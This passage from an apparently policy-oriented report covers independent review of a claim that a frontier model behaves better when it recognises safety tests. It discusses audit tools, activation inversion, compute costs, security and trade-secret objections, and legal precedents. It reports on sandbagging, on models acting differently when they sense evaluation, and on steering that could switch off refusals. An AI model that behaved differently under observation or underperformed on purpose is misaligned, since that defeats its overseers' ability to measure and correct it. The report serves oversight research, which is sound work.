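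Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from post-training and mostly searched there. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake, so the records should at least show which stage of training each document belongs to.

*AuditBench* tests what auditors can do without training data. It has 56 models, covering 14 hidden behaviours with four training recipes each. An AI agent that could only chat with a model, and had ten guesses, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write varied texts for the audited model to continue.

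Such tools work partly because they bring out traces of the training data. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When an agent had it write the user's side of conversations, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, agents found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. But on the hardest models to audit, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so these tools can't reliably replace training records.

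In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to find models that deliberately did badly on tests. The organisers withheld the training data and the original models to imitate a realistic outside evaluation, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough. Training data can make black-box access much more useful, because the auditor can use it to decide what to ask. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents read the data that a customer had submitted for fine-tuning and wrote tests for whatever it seemed to teach. The agents could detect even attacks hidden in a cipher.

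In the example, the reviewer mainly needs to check whether the model was trained on scenarios like the 200. If it was, it may have learned to behave well in them without recognising them as tests. Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviours to training data by searching for key phrases and commands. The developer could run such searches for the reviewer and return only counts and short excerpts, though an exact search misses paraphrases.

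### Private conversations and redaction

Real user conversations are valuable comparison inputs but difficult to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used chats from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. Under European privacy law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, so permission to train on a chat doesn't automatically cover showing it to an outside reviewer. Employees' sessions are easier to share because the company can ask the employees for permission, but the sessions may contain passwords and unreleased code.

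The developer could redact the text, but a token's activations depend on everything before it, so removing a name near the top of a transcript changes the activations of every later token. Replacing names with invented ones of similar length probably does less harm. The developer can run the model on both the original and the altered text and report how much the feature's strength changes, but the reviewer then has to trust that comparison.

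Another option is to withhold the text and share only the activations, though these would not be anonymous either. The reviewer could still measure how often the feature was active, but could not judge whether its label was accurate or see whether the word "evaluation" had activated it.

### Recovering text from activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never produce identical activations in a standard language model. The proof assumes random starting weights and ordinary training, and someone could deliberately build exceptions. They also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with identical activations in any model they tested.

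One method for recovering a text from recorded activations works token by token, because the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs candidates for the first token through the model and keeps the one whose activations match the recording. The attacker then appends candidates for the second token to the first, tests them the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

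This method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used gradients to pick likely candidates, so it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

The models were small and the prompts were short. The method also needs the activations at every token for one layer, and a way to compute activations for the candidates. In the example, the reviewer would have both, because the agreement lets them read activations for any text. At the rate measured on Llama, recovering a whole 20,000-token transcript would take more than 5 million trials, but filling in a redacted three-token name would take about 800. A reviewer without access to gradients could work through a list of likely names. Sharing redacted text with the original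 activations is therefore almost the same as sharing the unredacted text.

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they need the same legal protection as the prompt. The Hamburg data protection commissioner's argument that a model's weights are not personal data concerns training data absorbed into the weights, not activations computed from one user's message. A court might not adopt the researchers' view of the law, but a developer could no longer reasonably describe such activations as anonymous. The verbaliser's output also needs care because it sometimes includes word-for-word passages from the underlying text.

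Sharing only the disputed feature's strength at each token is much safer, because one number that is usually zero reveals far less than 16,384 numbers. But the reviewer could then check only the developer's counts.

### Reading on site, and data that no longer exists

The remaining option is to let the reviewer read the original text on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list suitable safeguards from other industries, including document rooms, temporary accounts and logs of which files a visitor opened. This keeps the analysis intact but is slow. A 20,000-token transcript is about 15,000 words and takes about an hour to read, so one person would need nearly eight working weeks to read a sample of 300. Critics also cannot check the reviewer's judgements against the text afterwards.

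On-site reading also suits hazardous material, such as working exploits or details of dangerous biology. If the developer left such transcripts out of the comparison set, the set would lose real conversations that resemble safety tests, and the feature would look more specific than it is.

Copyright mostly affects the corpus used to train the dictionary. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 as "a proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A developer may not have the right to copy some of its corpus for an outsider. It could let the reviewer train a new dictionary on its machines without seeing the text, but the reviewer could not check what the corpus contained. Using a public corpus avoids the legal problem, but the resulting dictionary may not contain the feature.

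Nothing fully replaces a transcript that the developer deleted before the dispute began. Suppose 300 of the 2,000 agent transcripts are gone, and the reviewer finds the disputed pattern in 34 of the remaining 1,700, or 2%. The rate in the full pool could be anywhere from 1.7% to 16.7%. The 2% figure is still a good estimate if the deletions followed a routine schedule, but not if someone chose what to delete. Keeping the activations after deleting the text doesn't get around a privacy rule, since someone may be able to recover the text from them. A developer can avoid most of these problems by saving the exact inputs and a random sample of the pool on the day it publishes, with permission from the people whose conversations are included.

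## Computing power, storage and time

Most of the reviewer's work on the example model is cheap. Re-running the developer's analysis and testing the critics' objection would take a few hundred hours on GPUs, the chips that run large AI models, and cost a few thousand dollars. Training a new dictionary costs more, and one as large as Anthropic's biggest could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

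The estimates below assume that one GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

### Reading finished transcripts

The example model's weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), and an H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the model needs at least 13 H100s. In practice it needs 16, because GPUs usually come in machines of eight and the model also needs working memory.

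Reading a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses. The developer's 2,000 transcripts contain 40 million tokens, so reading them takes

$$\frac{40\text{ million} \times 2 \times 50\text{ billion}}{400\text{ trillion per second}} = 10{,}000\text{ seconds}$$

or about 3 GPU-hours. Sixteen GPUs would finish in ten minutes. This leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and might add half as much again for transcripts this long.

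One layer's activations are 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 32,768 bytes per token and 1.3 TB for all the transcripts, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving only the disputed feature's strength would take 80 MB.

Outsiders have done similar work on open models of the same size. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on 3 billion tokens. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines finished in six hours. That is 1,750 tokens per second per GPU, compared with the 4,000 used in the estimate above, so the work may take two or three times as much GPU time as estimated. Even at Goodfire's speed, one machine could process the 2,000 transcripts in 48 minutes.

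*vLLM-Lens* introduces a free tool that adds probes and steering to vLLM, a popular program for running models. The tool was released through the UK AI Security Institute's code repository. On 16 H100s, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, or about 1.2 GPU-hours.

### Generating new runs

Testing the critics' objection requires new runs in which the model generates text, and these take far more GPU time per token. A model can process many tokens at once when it reads a finished text, but it has to write them one at a time. The GPUs have to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token, and they spend much of their time waiting. Goodfire avoided this by recording activations only from existing text.

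The written agreement for the example calls for running the original 200 scenarios with and without suppression, then 325 new ones under 12 conditions: no steering, the disputed feature and ten controls. That makes 4,300 runs. At 20,000 tokens each, the total is 86 million tokens. This estimate assumes the model writes every token, which overstates the work because some of the text will be instructions and tool outputs. If 16 GPUs handle 32 runs at a time and each run advances by 30 tokens per second, the job takes about 25 hours, or 400 GPU-hours, compared with 6 GPU-hours for the arithmetic alone.

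If the controls have some effect, but a smaller one than the feature, the reviewer may need 1,600 scenarios per condition. Twelve conditions would then take nearly five days and about 1,800 GPU-hours.

### Training a new dictionary

Counting both encoder and decoder weights, a dictionary of 1 million features has

$$2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 16{,}384 \approx 33\text{ billion parameters}$$

At two bytes per parameter, the finished file is 66 GB. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training on 10 billion tokens takes about 1,400 GPU-hours. Producing the activations takes about another 700 GPU-hours, or 1,600 at Goodfire's speed. Storing the activations would take 330 TB.

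The figure of 10 billion tokens is an assumption. Goodfire used 3 billion for a first pass and says tens of millions can be enough for smaller models. For Google's Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion per dictionary.

The size of the dictionary matters more. If the developer's dictionary had 34 million features, like the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained, training a new one of the same size on the same text would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of training steps rises with the computing budget, so a good dictionary of that size might need more text. They also found that rarer concepts tend to need larger dictionaries, so a reviewer who saved money by training a smaller one might never find the disputed feature.

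"Scaling Monosemanticity" does not give the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and leaves the units off some of its graphs, so outsiders cannot work out what Anthropic's dictionaries cost. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of the money achieved very little.

Google's Gemma Scope used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A single 34-million-feature dictionary for the example model would take roughly the same amount. Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22,000 TB) of activations. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them again, though this depends on the model and the hardware. A reviewer who copies the developer's settings exactly can avoid storing activations by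 training on them as the model produces them.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the larger successor project stored about 110 petabytes (110,000 TB) of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total, for models with no more than 27 billion parameters. Most of this went to covering every layer of five models in many variants, while a reviewer needs only one dictionary at one layer.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) sped up the training of dictionaries for the chat models by starting from ones already trained on the raw models. A reviewer could adapt the developer's dictionary to a later checkpoint in the same way. But this would be a poor test of whether the feature reappears, because the new dictionary would have the feature from the start. When *Gemma Scope 2* built a multi-layer tool out of single-layer dictionaries, the tool's features were still fairly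 close to their starting values at the end of training.

Re-fitting other tools can take much less computing power or much more. A linear probe for the example model has 16,385 numbers, and a laptop can train one in minutes. A new activation verbaliser would require retraining the model. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight it changes, so retraining every weight would take 16 TB, or 200 GPUs. Methods that train only a small add-on would need far fewer GPUs.

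### Prices

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists eight H100s at $41.53 an hour in most US regions, or $5.19 each. These rates are due for an update in October 2026. Smaller providers charge less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals was $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses Amazon's price.

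| Job on the example model | GPU-hours | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the 2,000 transcripts | 3 | $16 | Permission |
| Re-run, new scenarios and ten controls (4,300 runs) | 400 | $2,100 | Permission |
| Larger test if the controls are inconclusive (19,200 runs) | 1,800 | $9,200 | Permission |
| New dictionary, 1 million features | 2,100 | $11,000 | Permission, then staff time |
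| New dictionary, 34 million features | 46,500 | $240,000 | Computing as well as permission |

Training new dictionaries is poor value. Paulo and Belrose found that about a third of a dictionary's features had no match in eight others trained on the same data. Eight new dictionaries of 1 million features would cost about $60,000 and could easily miss a good feature. The 4,300 runs cost a small fraction of that and test the point in dispute.

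### Why the real bill is higher

The estimates in the table do not allow for failed jobs, so tripling them is a sensible precaution. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), training 16 dictionaries on a language model took 84 H100-hours, but evaluating them at many points during training took 500 to 650. The estimated total for the project was two to three times the sum of the itemised runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, and leaves out exploratory runs.

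Idle hardware can cost more than the computation. The reviewer will spend most of the time reading transcripts, fixing code and arguing about unclear cases, and Amazon charges for the whole reservation up front. Sixteen H100s reserved for four weeks cost about $56,000, even if the main test uses them for only 25 hours. Eight H200s would cost about $32,000 and have just enough memory for the weights, but they leave less room to run scenarios in parallel. A developer with its own data centre can largely avoid this waste by using the GPUs for other work between the reviewer's jobs.

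Agent scenarios also leave GPUs idle while the model's tools run. When the model compiles a program or searches a large set of files, the tool may run for longer than the model does.

### Engineering and staff time

Getting the software to work is often harder than paying for the GPUs. Goodfire had to modify SGLang, a program built to serve models to many users quickly. Such programs join tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and cut long texts into pieces, so the code that records activations has to match each activation to its token.

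Copying activations off the GPU can also slow the model badly. Goodfire's code first copies them to spare memory on the same GPU. Separate processes then move them to ordinary memory and to disk while the model keeps running. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken nearly a week instead of six hours.

Open models no longer require all this work. The *vLLM-Lens* tool ran 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives in one single-GPU test, and about 20% slower than vLLM with no recording. It can apply different steering to different requests in the same batch, so all ten controls could run at the same time. It works only on the running total that passes from layer to layer, but according to the write-up, AI coding agents can add other recording points fairly easily.

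However fast an engine is, a reviewer should check its outputs before the real work starts, by running a few short texts for which the developer has already saved the activations and comparing the results. Neuronpedia released its own engine in August 2026. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports comparing its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other engines and finding several errors in the others.

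These tools may not run on a developer's private model. The developer's research code may depend on an internal serving system and on chips that outsiders rarely use. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, trained their dictionaries on Google's TPUs. The reviewer will therefore need help from a company engineer who knows the system, probably full-time for the first week and a few hours a day after that. The engineer's time may well cost the developer more than the 400 GPU-hours.

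Four weeks seems about right for the example. The reviewer would spend the first week getting the tools to reproduce known activations, the next two on the re-run, the controls and the tests of the label, and the last repeating failed jobs and settling unclear cases. This matches Charnock and colleagues' minimum for their lowest level of access. Training a new dictionary of 1 million features would add at least five days on 16 GPUs. A dictionary of 34 million features would not fit in those GPUs' memory during training.

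Reviewers can save some of this time by rehearsing on an open model such as Kimi. They can prepare the scenarios, steering code and grading before access begins, leaving the first week for whatever is specific to the developer's system.

### Who should supply and pay for the machines

The developer should normally supply the machines, because they already hold the weights and copying them elsewhere creates a security problem. It is also reasonable for the developer to pay, since it chose to publish the finding and even the tripled cost of both behavioural tests, about $34,000, is small compared with the cost of training a trillion-weight model.

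Whoever pays for the computing can stop the work when it suits them. A developer might fund the 4,300 runs, see an inconclusive result and decline to fund the other 19,200. The agreement should therefore give the reviewer a fixed allowance before anyone sees a result, say 6,600 GPU-hours for both tests, to spend without asking permission for each job. A larger allowance might be wasted, since extra computing did little to improve Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors. If the critics also want a 34-million-feature dictionary, it seems fair to ask them to pay for it, since failing to find the feature in it would prove little.

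Public money could also pay for the computing, and there is a precedent. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes a $9 million US National Science Foundation award to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared national system for experiments on AI models as they run. According to the project, studying the internals of the largest models takes computing that is "not practical at institutional scale". That is true of building a permanent facility, but a single review costs much less. At Amazon's price for 16 H100s over four weeks, $9 million would pay for the machines in about 160 reviews, though the developer would still have to agree to each one.

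## Developers' security and trade-secret objections

Permission is the main obstacle to nearly every job on the example model, and a developer may have good reasons to withhold it. Rivals and foreign governments would like a copy of the model, and users expect their conversations to stay private. The risk depends on what the reviewer asks for. One feature's strength reveals almost nothing about how the developer built the model, a dictionary reveals the model's width, and the weights amount to a copy of the model.

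| Reviewer's request | What it could expose | Objection it raises |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's strength at each token | Hints about the text | Users' data, if the text is private |
| Steering on the developer's server, with text returned | Answers the model would normally refuse to give | Hazardous use, copying of abilities |
| The dictionary file | The model's width | Disclosure of architecture |
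| Activations in bulk | The text behind them, and material for an imitation | Users' data, copying of abilities |
| Training records | Data sources and methods | Disclosure of training methods |
| The activation verbaliser, or the weights | Everything | Theft |

Every request also takes up staff time and relies on the reviewer's own security.

### Theft of the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which documents dozens of ways to steal weights. The 2026 report draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and comes from a Google-funded taskforce run by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

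Sharing weights with researchers has led to at least one leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outsiders, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues illustrate eight kinds of risk with real incidents, including the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The LLaMA leak is the only incident in which outside researchers had received a model to study. Companies disclose few incidents, so the list can't show that reviewers pose no risk, but it suggests that developers should avoid handing out copies.

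The reviewer of the example model doesn't need a copy of it. The 4,300 runs would return about 350 megabytes of text, roughly one three-thousandth of the size of the weights, so a cap on outgoing data could allow the results through while blocking a copy of the model. The verbaliser, however, has to stay on the developer's machines because it is itself a copy of the model.

A developer can still object that the reviewer's account is on a system connected to the weights, so an intruder who took over the account might be able to reach them. This risk is real and is a reason to isolate the reviewer's interface and close the account on time, but the developer has to manage the same risk for its own employees.

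### Architecture and training methods

Each feature's direction has one number for every activation in the layer, so anyone who opens the example model's dictionary can see that the model is 16,384 numbers wide, which a rival might find mildly useful. The developer could hide the width by letting the reviewer choose features by index number, but the reviewer would then have to trust the server to apply the right direction.

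A model's width is hard to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others showing that the token probabilities some interfaces return can reveal a model's size and architecture. Hurel and colleagues cite the same research as a demonstration that outsiders can steal part of a commercial model. This supports the developers' point that limited access can leak more than intended, but it also means that refusing to share a dictionary may protect a width that outsiders can already work out.

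Training methods are worth much more. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as high risk for "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model. A reviewer who asked for the example model's full training records would face a strong objection, but could mostly do without them, because the steering test doesn't use them and the developer can search them on the reviewer's behalf.

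### Copying the model's abilities

A rival can train its own model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through large numbers of automated queries. It did not allege a break-in. Any customer or reviewer can collect a model's answers.

However, the reviewer's 86 million tokens would make poor training material, because they would come from a narrow set of scenarios about breaking rules and steering would have disturbed the model in most of the runs. If the model is already on sale, a rival could buy better text as an ordinary customer. The objection is stronger for a model with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview, or when the reviewer sees raw reasoning that customers don't get.

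The objection is also stronger for bulk activations. Re-fitting a dictionary takes a huge quantity of them, and it is unclear how much they would help an imitator. The developer can avoid sharing them by training the new dictionary on its own machines. For the text, Hurel and colleagues suggest a contract that forbids collecting outputs for distillation, and checks for suspicious query patterns.

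### Using the model without its safeguards

To run the steering test, a reviewer needs a tool that can switch off parts of the model's behaviour. A reviewer who can suppress a test-awareness feature could also suppress refusals. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar worry about giving evaluators a version of the model that never refuses, because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

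Hurel and colleagues consider write access to a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They rate the risk as high for tampering with the model, bypassing its safety controls and using it for harm. But their category combines steering with retraining the weights and removing safety controls. Their tampering rating is too high for steering, because they define tampering as a lasting change that affects every later user, and steering ends with the run. Their harmful-use rating may be fair, since a single run can be enough to get a dangerous answer.

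The developer can limit this risk without blocking the test. After the developer freezes the checkpoint, the reviewer submits the scenarios and directions, and the developer checks that none of the tasks is dangerous in itself. The model's tools run in a closed sandbox, which is necessary for any test of whether the model misbehaves.

The developer will probably also want to keep its output filters on, which could distort the result. If a filter blocked 10 of the 325 runs under suppression and none of the normal runs, it could shift the difference between the two conditions by 3 percentage points, half the published effect. The reviewer therefore needs a record of every blocked run.

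### Users' conversations

The steering test uses invented scenarios, so it exposes no user data. The privacy objection applies when the reviewer wants real conversations, for example to check that the "this is a test" feature stays inactive in ordinary use. Those users never expected an outsider to read their chats. Sharing activations instead is no safer, because someone can recover text from them.

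American courts have recently weighed this objection. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the orders to hand over the conversations. Stein refused. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones had been tapped. The same article expects courts to require companies to remove identifying details and to rely on confidentiality orders, rather than let companies withhold everything.

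The law professor Matthew Sag says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that the data in the copyright suit goes to people who will analyse it and does not become public. The same point applies to giving data to an outside reviewer, though users might still reasonably object to strangers reading it.

The lawsuit also shows how much privacy users can lose when a dispute reaches court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to keep all ChatGPT outputs for the plaintiffs, including conversations users had deleted. A voluntary review can be far less intrusive. The reviewer of the example model might need 300 conversations, few enough for the developer to ask each user's permission.

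### Staff time and the reviewer's own security

A four-week review would take roughly 85 hours of a company engineer's time, nearly half of them in the first week. Lawyers and security staff would add more. The workload is modest, but the few people who understand the internal tools may also be preparing the next release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, to avoid negotiating each review from scratch, and having one staff member coordinate the review. The workload would become serious if every critic could demand a separate review, so it makes more sense for critics of the same finding to agree on one reviewer.

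The objection about the reviewer's security is harder to dismiss. A small nonprofit can't match the security of a company that prepares for attacks by foreign intelligence services, and a thief has reason to target the weaker partner. Hurel and colleagues describe such a case from August 2025, in which thieves stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce customer records.

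Some reviewers take security seriously. METR, for example, described its security measures in February 2026. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff log in with strong authentication, mostly from approved devices, and METR tests or audits its security at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date but not how well they work over time. An academic working alone would have few of these protections.

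The simplest answer is for the developer to keep the dictionary, activations and private transcripts. Anyone who breaks into the reviewer's laptop would then find only test scenarios, results and a login that soon expires.

Reviewers may remember confidential details after a review ends. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A developer could ask the reviewer not to work for a competitor for some months afterwards. A long ban would be a mistake because it would quickly rule out most of the few people who can do this work.

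### What makes information a trade secret

US federal law and EU law both protect information as a trade secret if, roughly, it is not generally known, has commercial value for that reason, and is subject to reasonable steps by its owner to keep it secret. The example model's weights and dictionary would almost certainly qualify. Its width qualifies only as long as outsiders can't easily work it out, and the published counts of 6 and 18 don't qualify.

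Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement does not normally end its legal protection, because the law requires reasonable steps to keep the secret and such an agreement is one of them. Companies rely on this when they share secrets with employees and suppliers. Courts impose the same duty by order. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from copyright litigation over AI training, binds experts and consultants as well as the parties. The *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) sets separate terms for source code.

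If a reviewer breaks a confidentiality agreement, the developer can sue, but a court can't restore a trade secret once it is widely known. The developer therefore needs practical security as well as a contract.

Trade-secret law protects owners against people who take or leak their secrets. It doesn't stop an owner from showing a secret to a reviewer, so a developer that refuses on trade-secret grounds is making a choice, though it may have less choice about data or software it licensed from others. Trade-secret law also doesn't entitle a reviewer to see anything.

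Regulators already look at some closely held material. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) notes that the EU's rules for very large online platforms give auditors access to source code. EU checks on high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data.

### Source code in a murder case

The closest court precedent for the reviewer's situation concerns DNA software. In 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for traditional analysis, so the state sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's program, TrueAllele, estimates how much better a sample fits a particular person than an unrelated stranger, and it linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code to check that the program did what the company said, but Cybergenetics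 called the code a trade secret.

The company offered to let an expert view the code, but on terms that would have made the viewing nearly useless. The expert would have to use an isolated computer under video surveillance and take notes only by hand, and any breach would bring an automatic $1 million fine. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he needed to run the program, not just read it. The defence proposed an isolated computer with the necessary software, screenshots of relevant lines, sealed court filings and a ban on experts with a stake in competing products.

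In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three appeal judges reversed a trial judge's refusal to give Pickett access to the code. They agreed that the code was a trade secret but held that he was entitled to it under a protective order. Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) explains that they sent the case back to the trial court to compel production on those terms.

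The judges set out four factors for such requests: whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. A reviewer could apply these almost directly by naming each file, saying which test needs it, and proposing how to protect it.

The company's own evidence did not impress the judges. TrueAllele had been through 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. New York City's DNA program, FST, had also passed validation studies. When outsiders obtained its code, they found that it dropped some DNA locations from its calculations without telling the user, and New York stopped using it.

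The precedent is weaker than it may look. The Superior Court of New Jersey acknowledged that eighteen other courts had refused independent review of TrueAllele's code, and that testing, not reading the code, had first exposed errors in a rival program, STRmix. STRmix's makers complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed their software (STRmix, 2021).

The ruling also rests on a criminal defendant's right to a fair hearing, which critics of a system card don't have. The finding that a company's secrets and an outsider's inspection can coexist still applies here, as does Adams's point about running the program. A reviewer who could look at the example model's files but not steer the model would be in the position Adams objected to.

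### Training data in the copyright suits

OpenAI has already opened its training data, some of the most sensitive data an AI company holds, to authors suing it in San Francisco. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the data would be on an offline computer at OpenAI's office. Visitors would have to show identification, sign a log and accept a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy the data into them. Both sides agreed to this protocol and a magistrate judge adopted it, as Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports.

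Anthropic accepted similar terms in another lawsuit brought by authors. The *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* (2025) provides for a secure room and an offline computer with Python and several standard data-analysis packages. Anthropic also agreed to install other search tools that the inspectors reasonably requested. These terms are much closer to what a reviewer of an interpretability finding needs than the pen and paper Cybergenetics allowed.

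The newspapers' inspection in New York went less smoothly. OpenAI gave their lawyers two virtual machines on its servers for searching the training data. According to Dataconomy, the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of November 2024 before OpenAI engineers mistakenly erased the search data on one machine. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work at significant cost. OpenAI also capped the number of queries The Times could send to the model and charged retail prices for queries beyond the cap, according to Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024).

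In July 2026, the publishers made a more serious accusation and asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They say OpenAI misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and chat logs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026). They also accuse it of deleting conversation logs, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. These are one side's allegations, and OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the wider case. The publishers' copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

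In these accounts, the company that held the data caused the trouble. None includes a leak by the inspectors, though leaks may go unreported. Given the newspapers' experience, a reviewer should keep a backup that the developer's staff can't erase. The agreement should also require the developer to list its existing search tools. The publishers could ask a judge to step in, but a reviewer working under a voluntary arrangement has only the contract, so it needs to specify who settles disputes.

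### Conditions instead of refusal

The RUSI taskforce holds that security should determine how outsiders get access, not whether they get it. The first recommendation in the think tank's online summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls for every kind of risk they identify except tampering with the model, or seven of the eight. Most are ordinary cybersecurity practices, such as giving people only the access they need, recording what they do and ending their access automatically.

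The report's risk ratings are expert judgements, described as indicative. The report also deliberately leaves sufficient access undefined, so a developer could adopt every control in it and still offer too little access for the steering test. But it makes a blanket refusal harder to defend. A developer that objects to a request can now fairly be expected to say which risk it fears, which part of the request creates that risk and why the available controls would not be enough.

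### What a leak costs, and what a delay costs

Developers are right that a leak of the weights can't be undone, while a postponed review can start again next month. If a leak would cost the developer $10 billion, even a one-in-10,000 chance of one has an expected cost of $1 million, about 30 times the computing budget for both behavioural tests. The figures are invented and leave out the harm that thieves could do to everyone else, but they show why it is reasonable to refuse a copy of the weights to a reviewer who can manage without one. They don't justify refusing the steering test unless a well-isolated interface adds a similar risk.

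Waiting can also do harm if the developer's finding is true. The 9% rate of forbidden actions under suppression may then be a better estimate than the usual 3% of how often the model takes such actions when it believes a situation is real. At the higher rate, the model would take 900 forbidden actions in 10,000 such situations instead of 300. As long as critics can blame the difference on damage from steering, the developer has an excuse not to retrain the model, and customers go on relying on the lower figure. If the model deletes a log in the meantime, the log may be as hard to recover as a leaked file.

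Resuming a postponed review also requires that its materials still exist. For the example model, the checkpoint, a dictionary of 34 million features and one layer's activations for all 2,000 transcripts take up less than 5 terabytes, which costs very little to store. A developer that postpones a review on security grounds should commit to keeping these files, the code and the transcripts, and should set a date to reconsider the request while the model is still in use.

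## Secure enclaves, remote interfaces and proof of which model was run

A developer may accept that the steering test is worth doing but still worry about what will leave its machines, while the reviewer worries about whether the results came from the disputed checkpoint. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, can help with both concerns. It hides each side's files from the other and reports which files it loaded. In 2026, outside evaluators used one to test a commercial Google model, though only by sending the model prompts.

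### How an enclave review runs

An enclave's protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who copied the memory would get scrambled data.

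Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for two parties who both have something to hide. For the example model, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer supplies a mock model that accepts the same commands as the real one but has made-up weights. The reviewer uses it to write and test the steering and scoring code.
2. One party starts the enclave on a suitable machine. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
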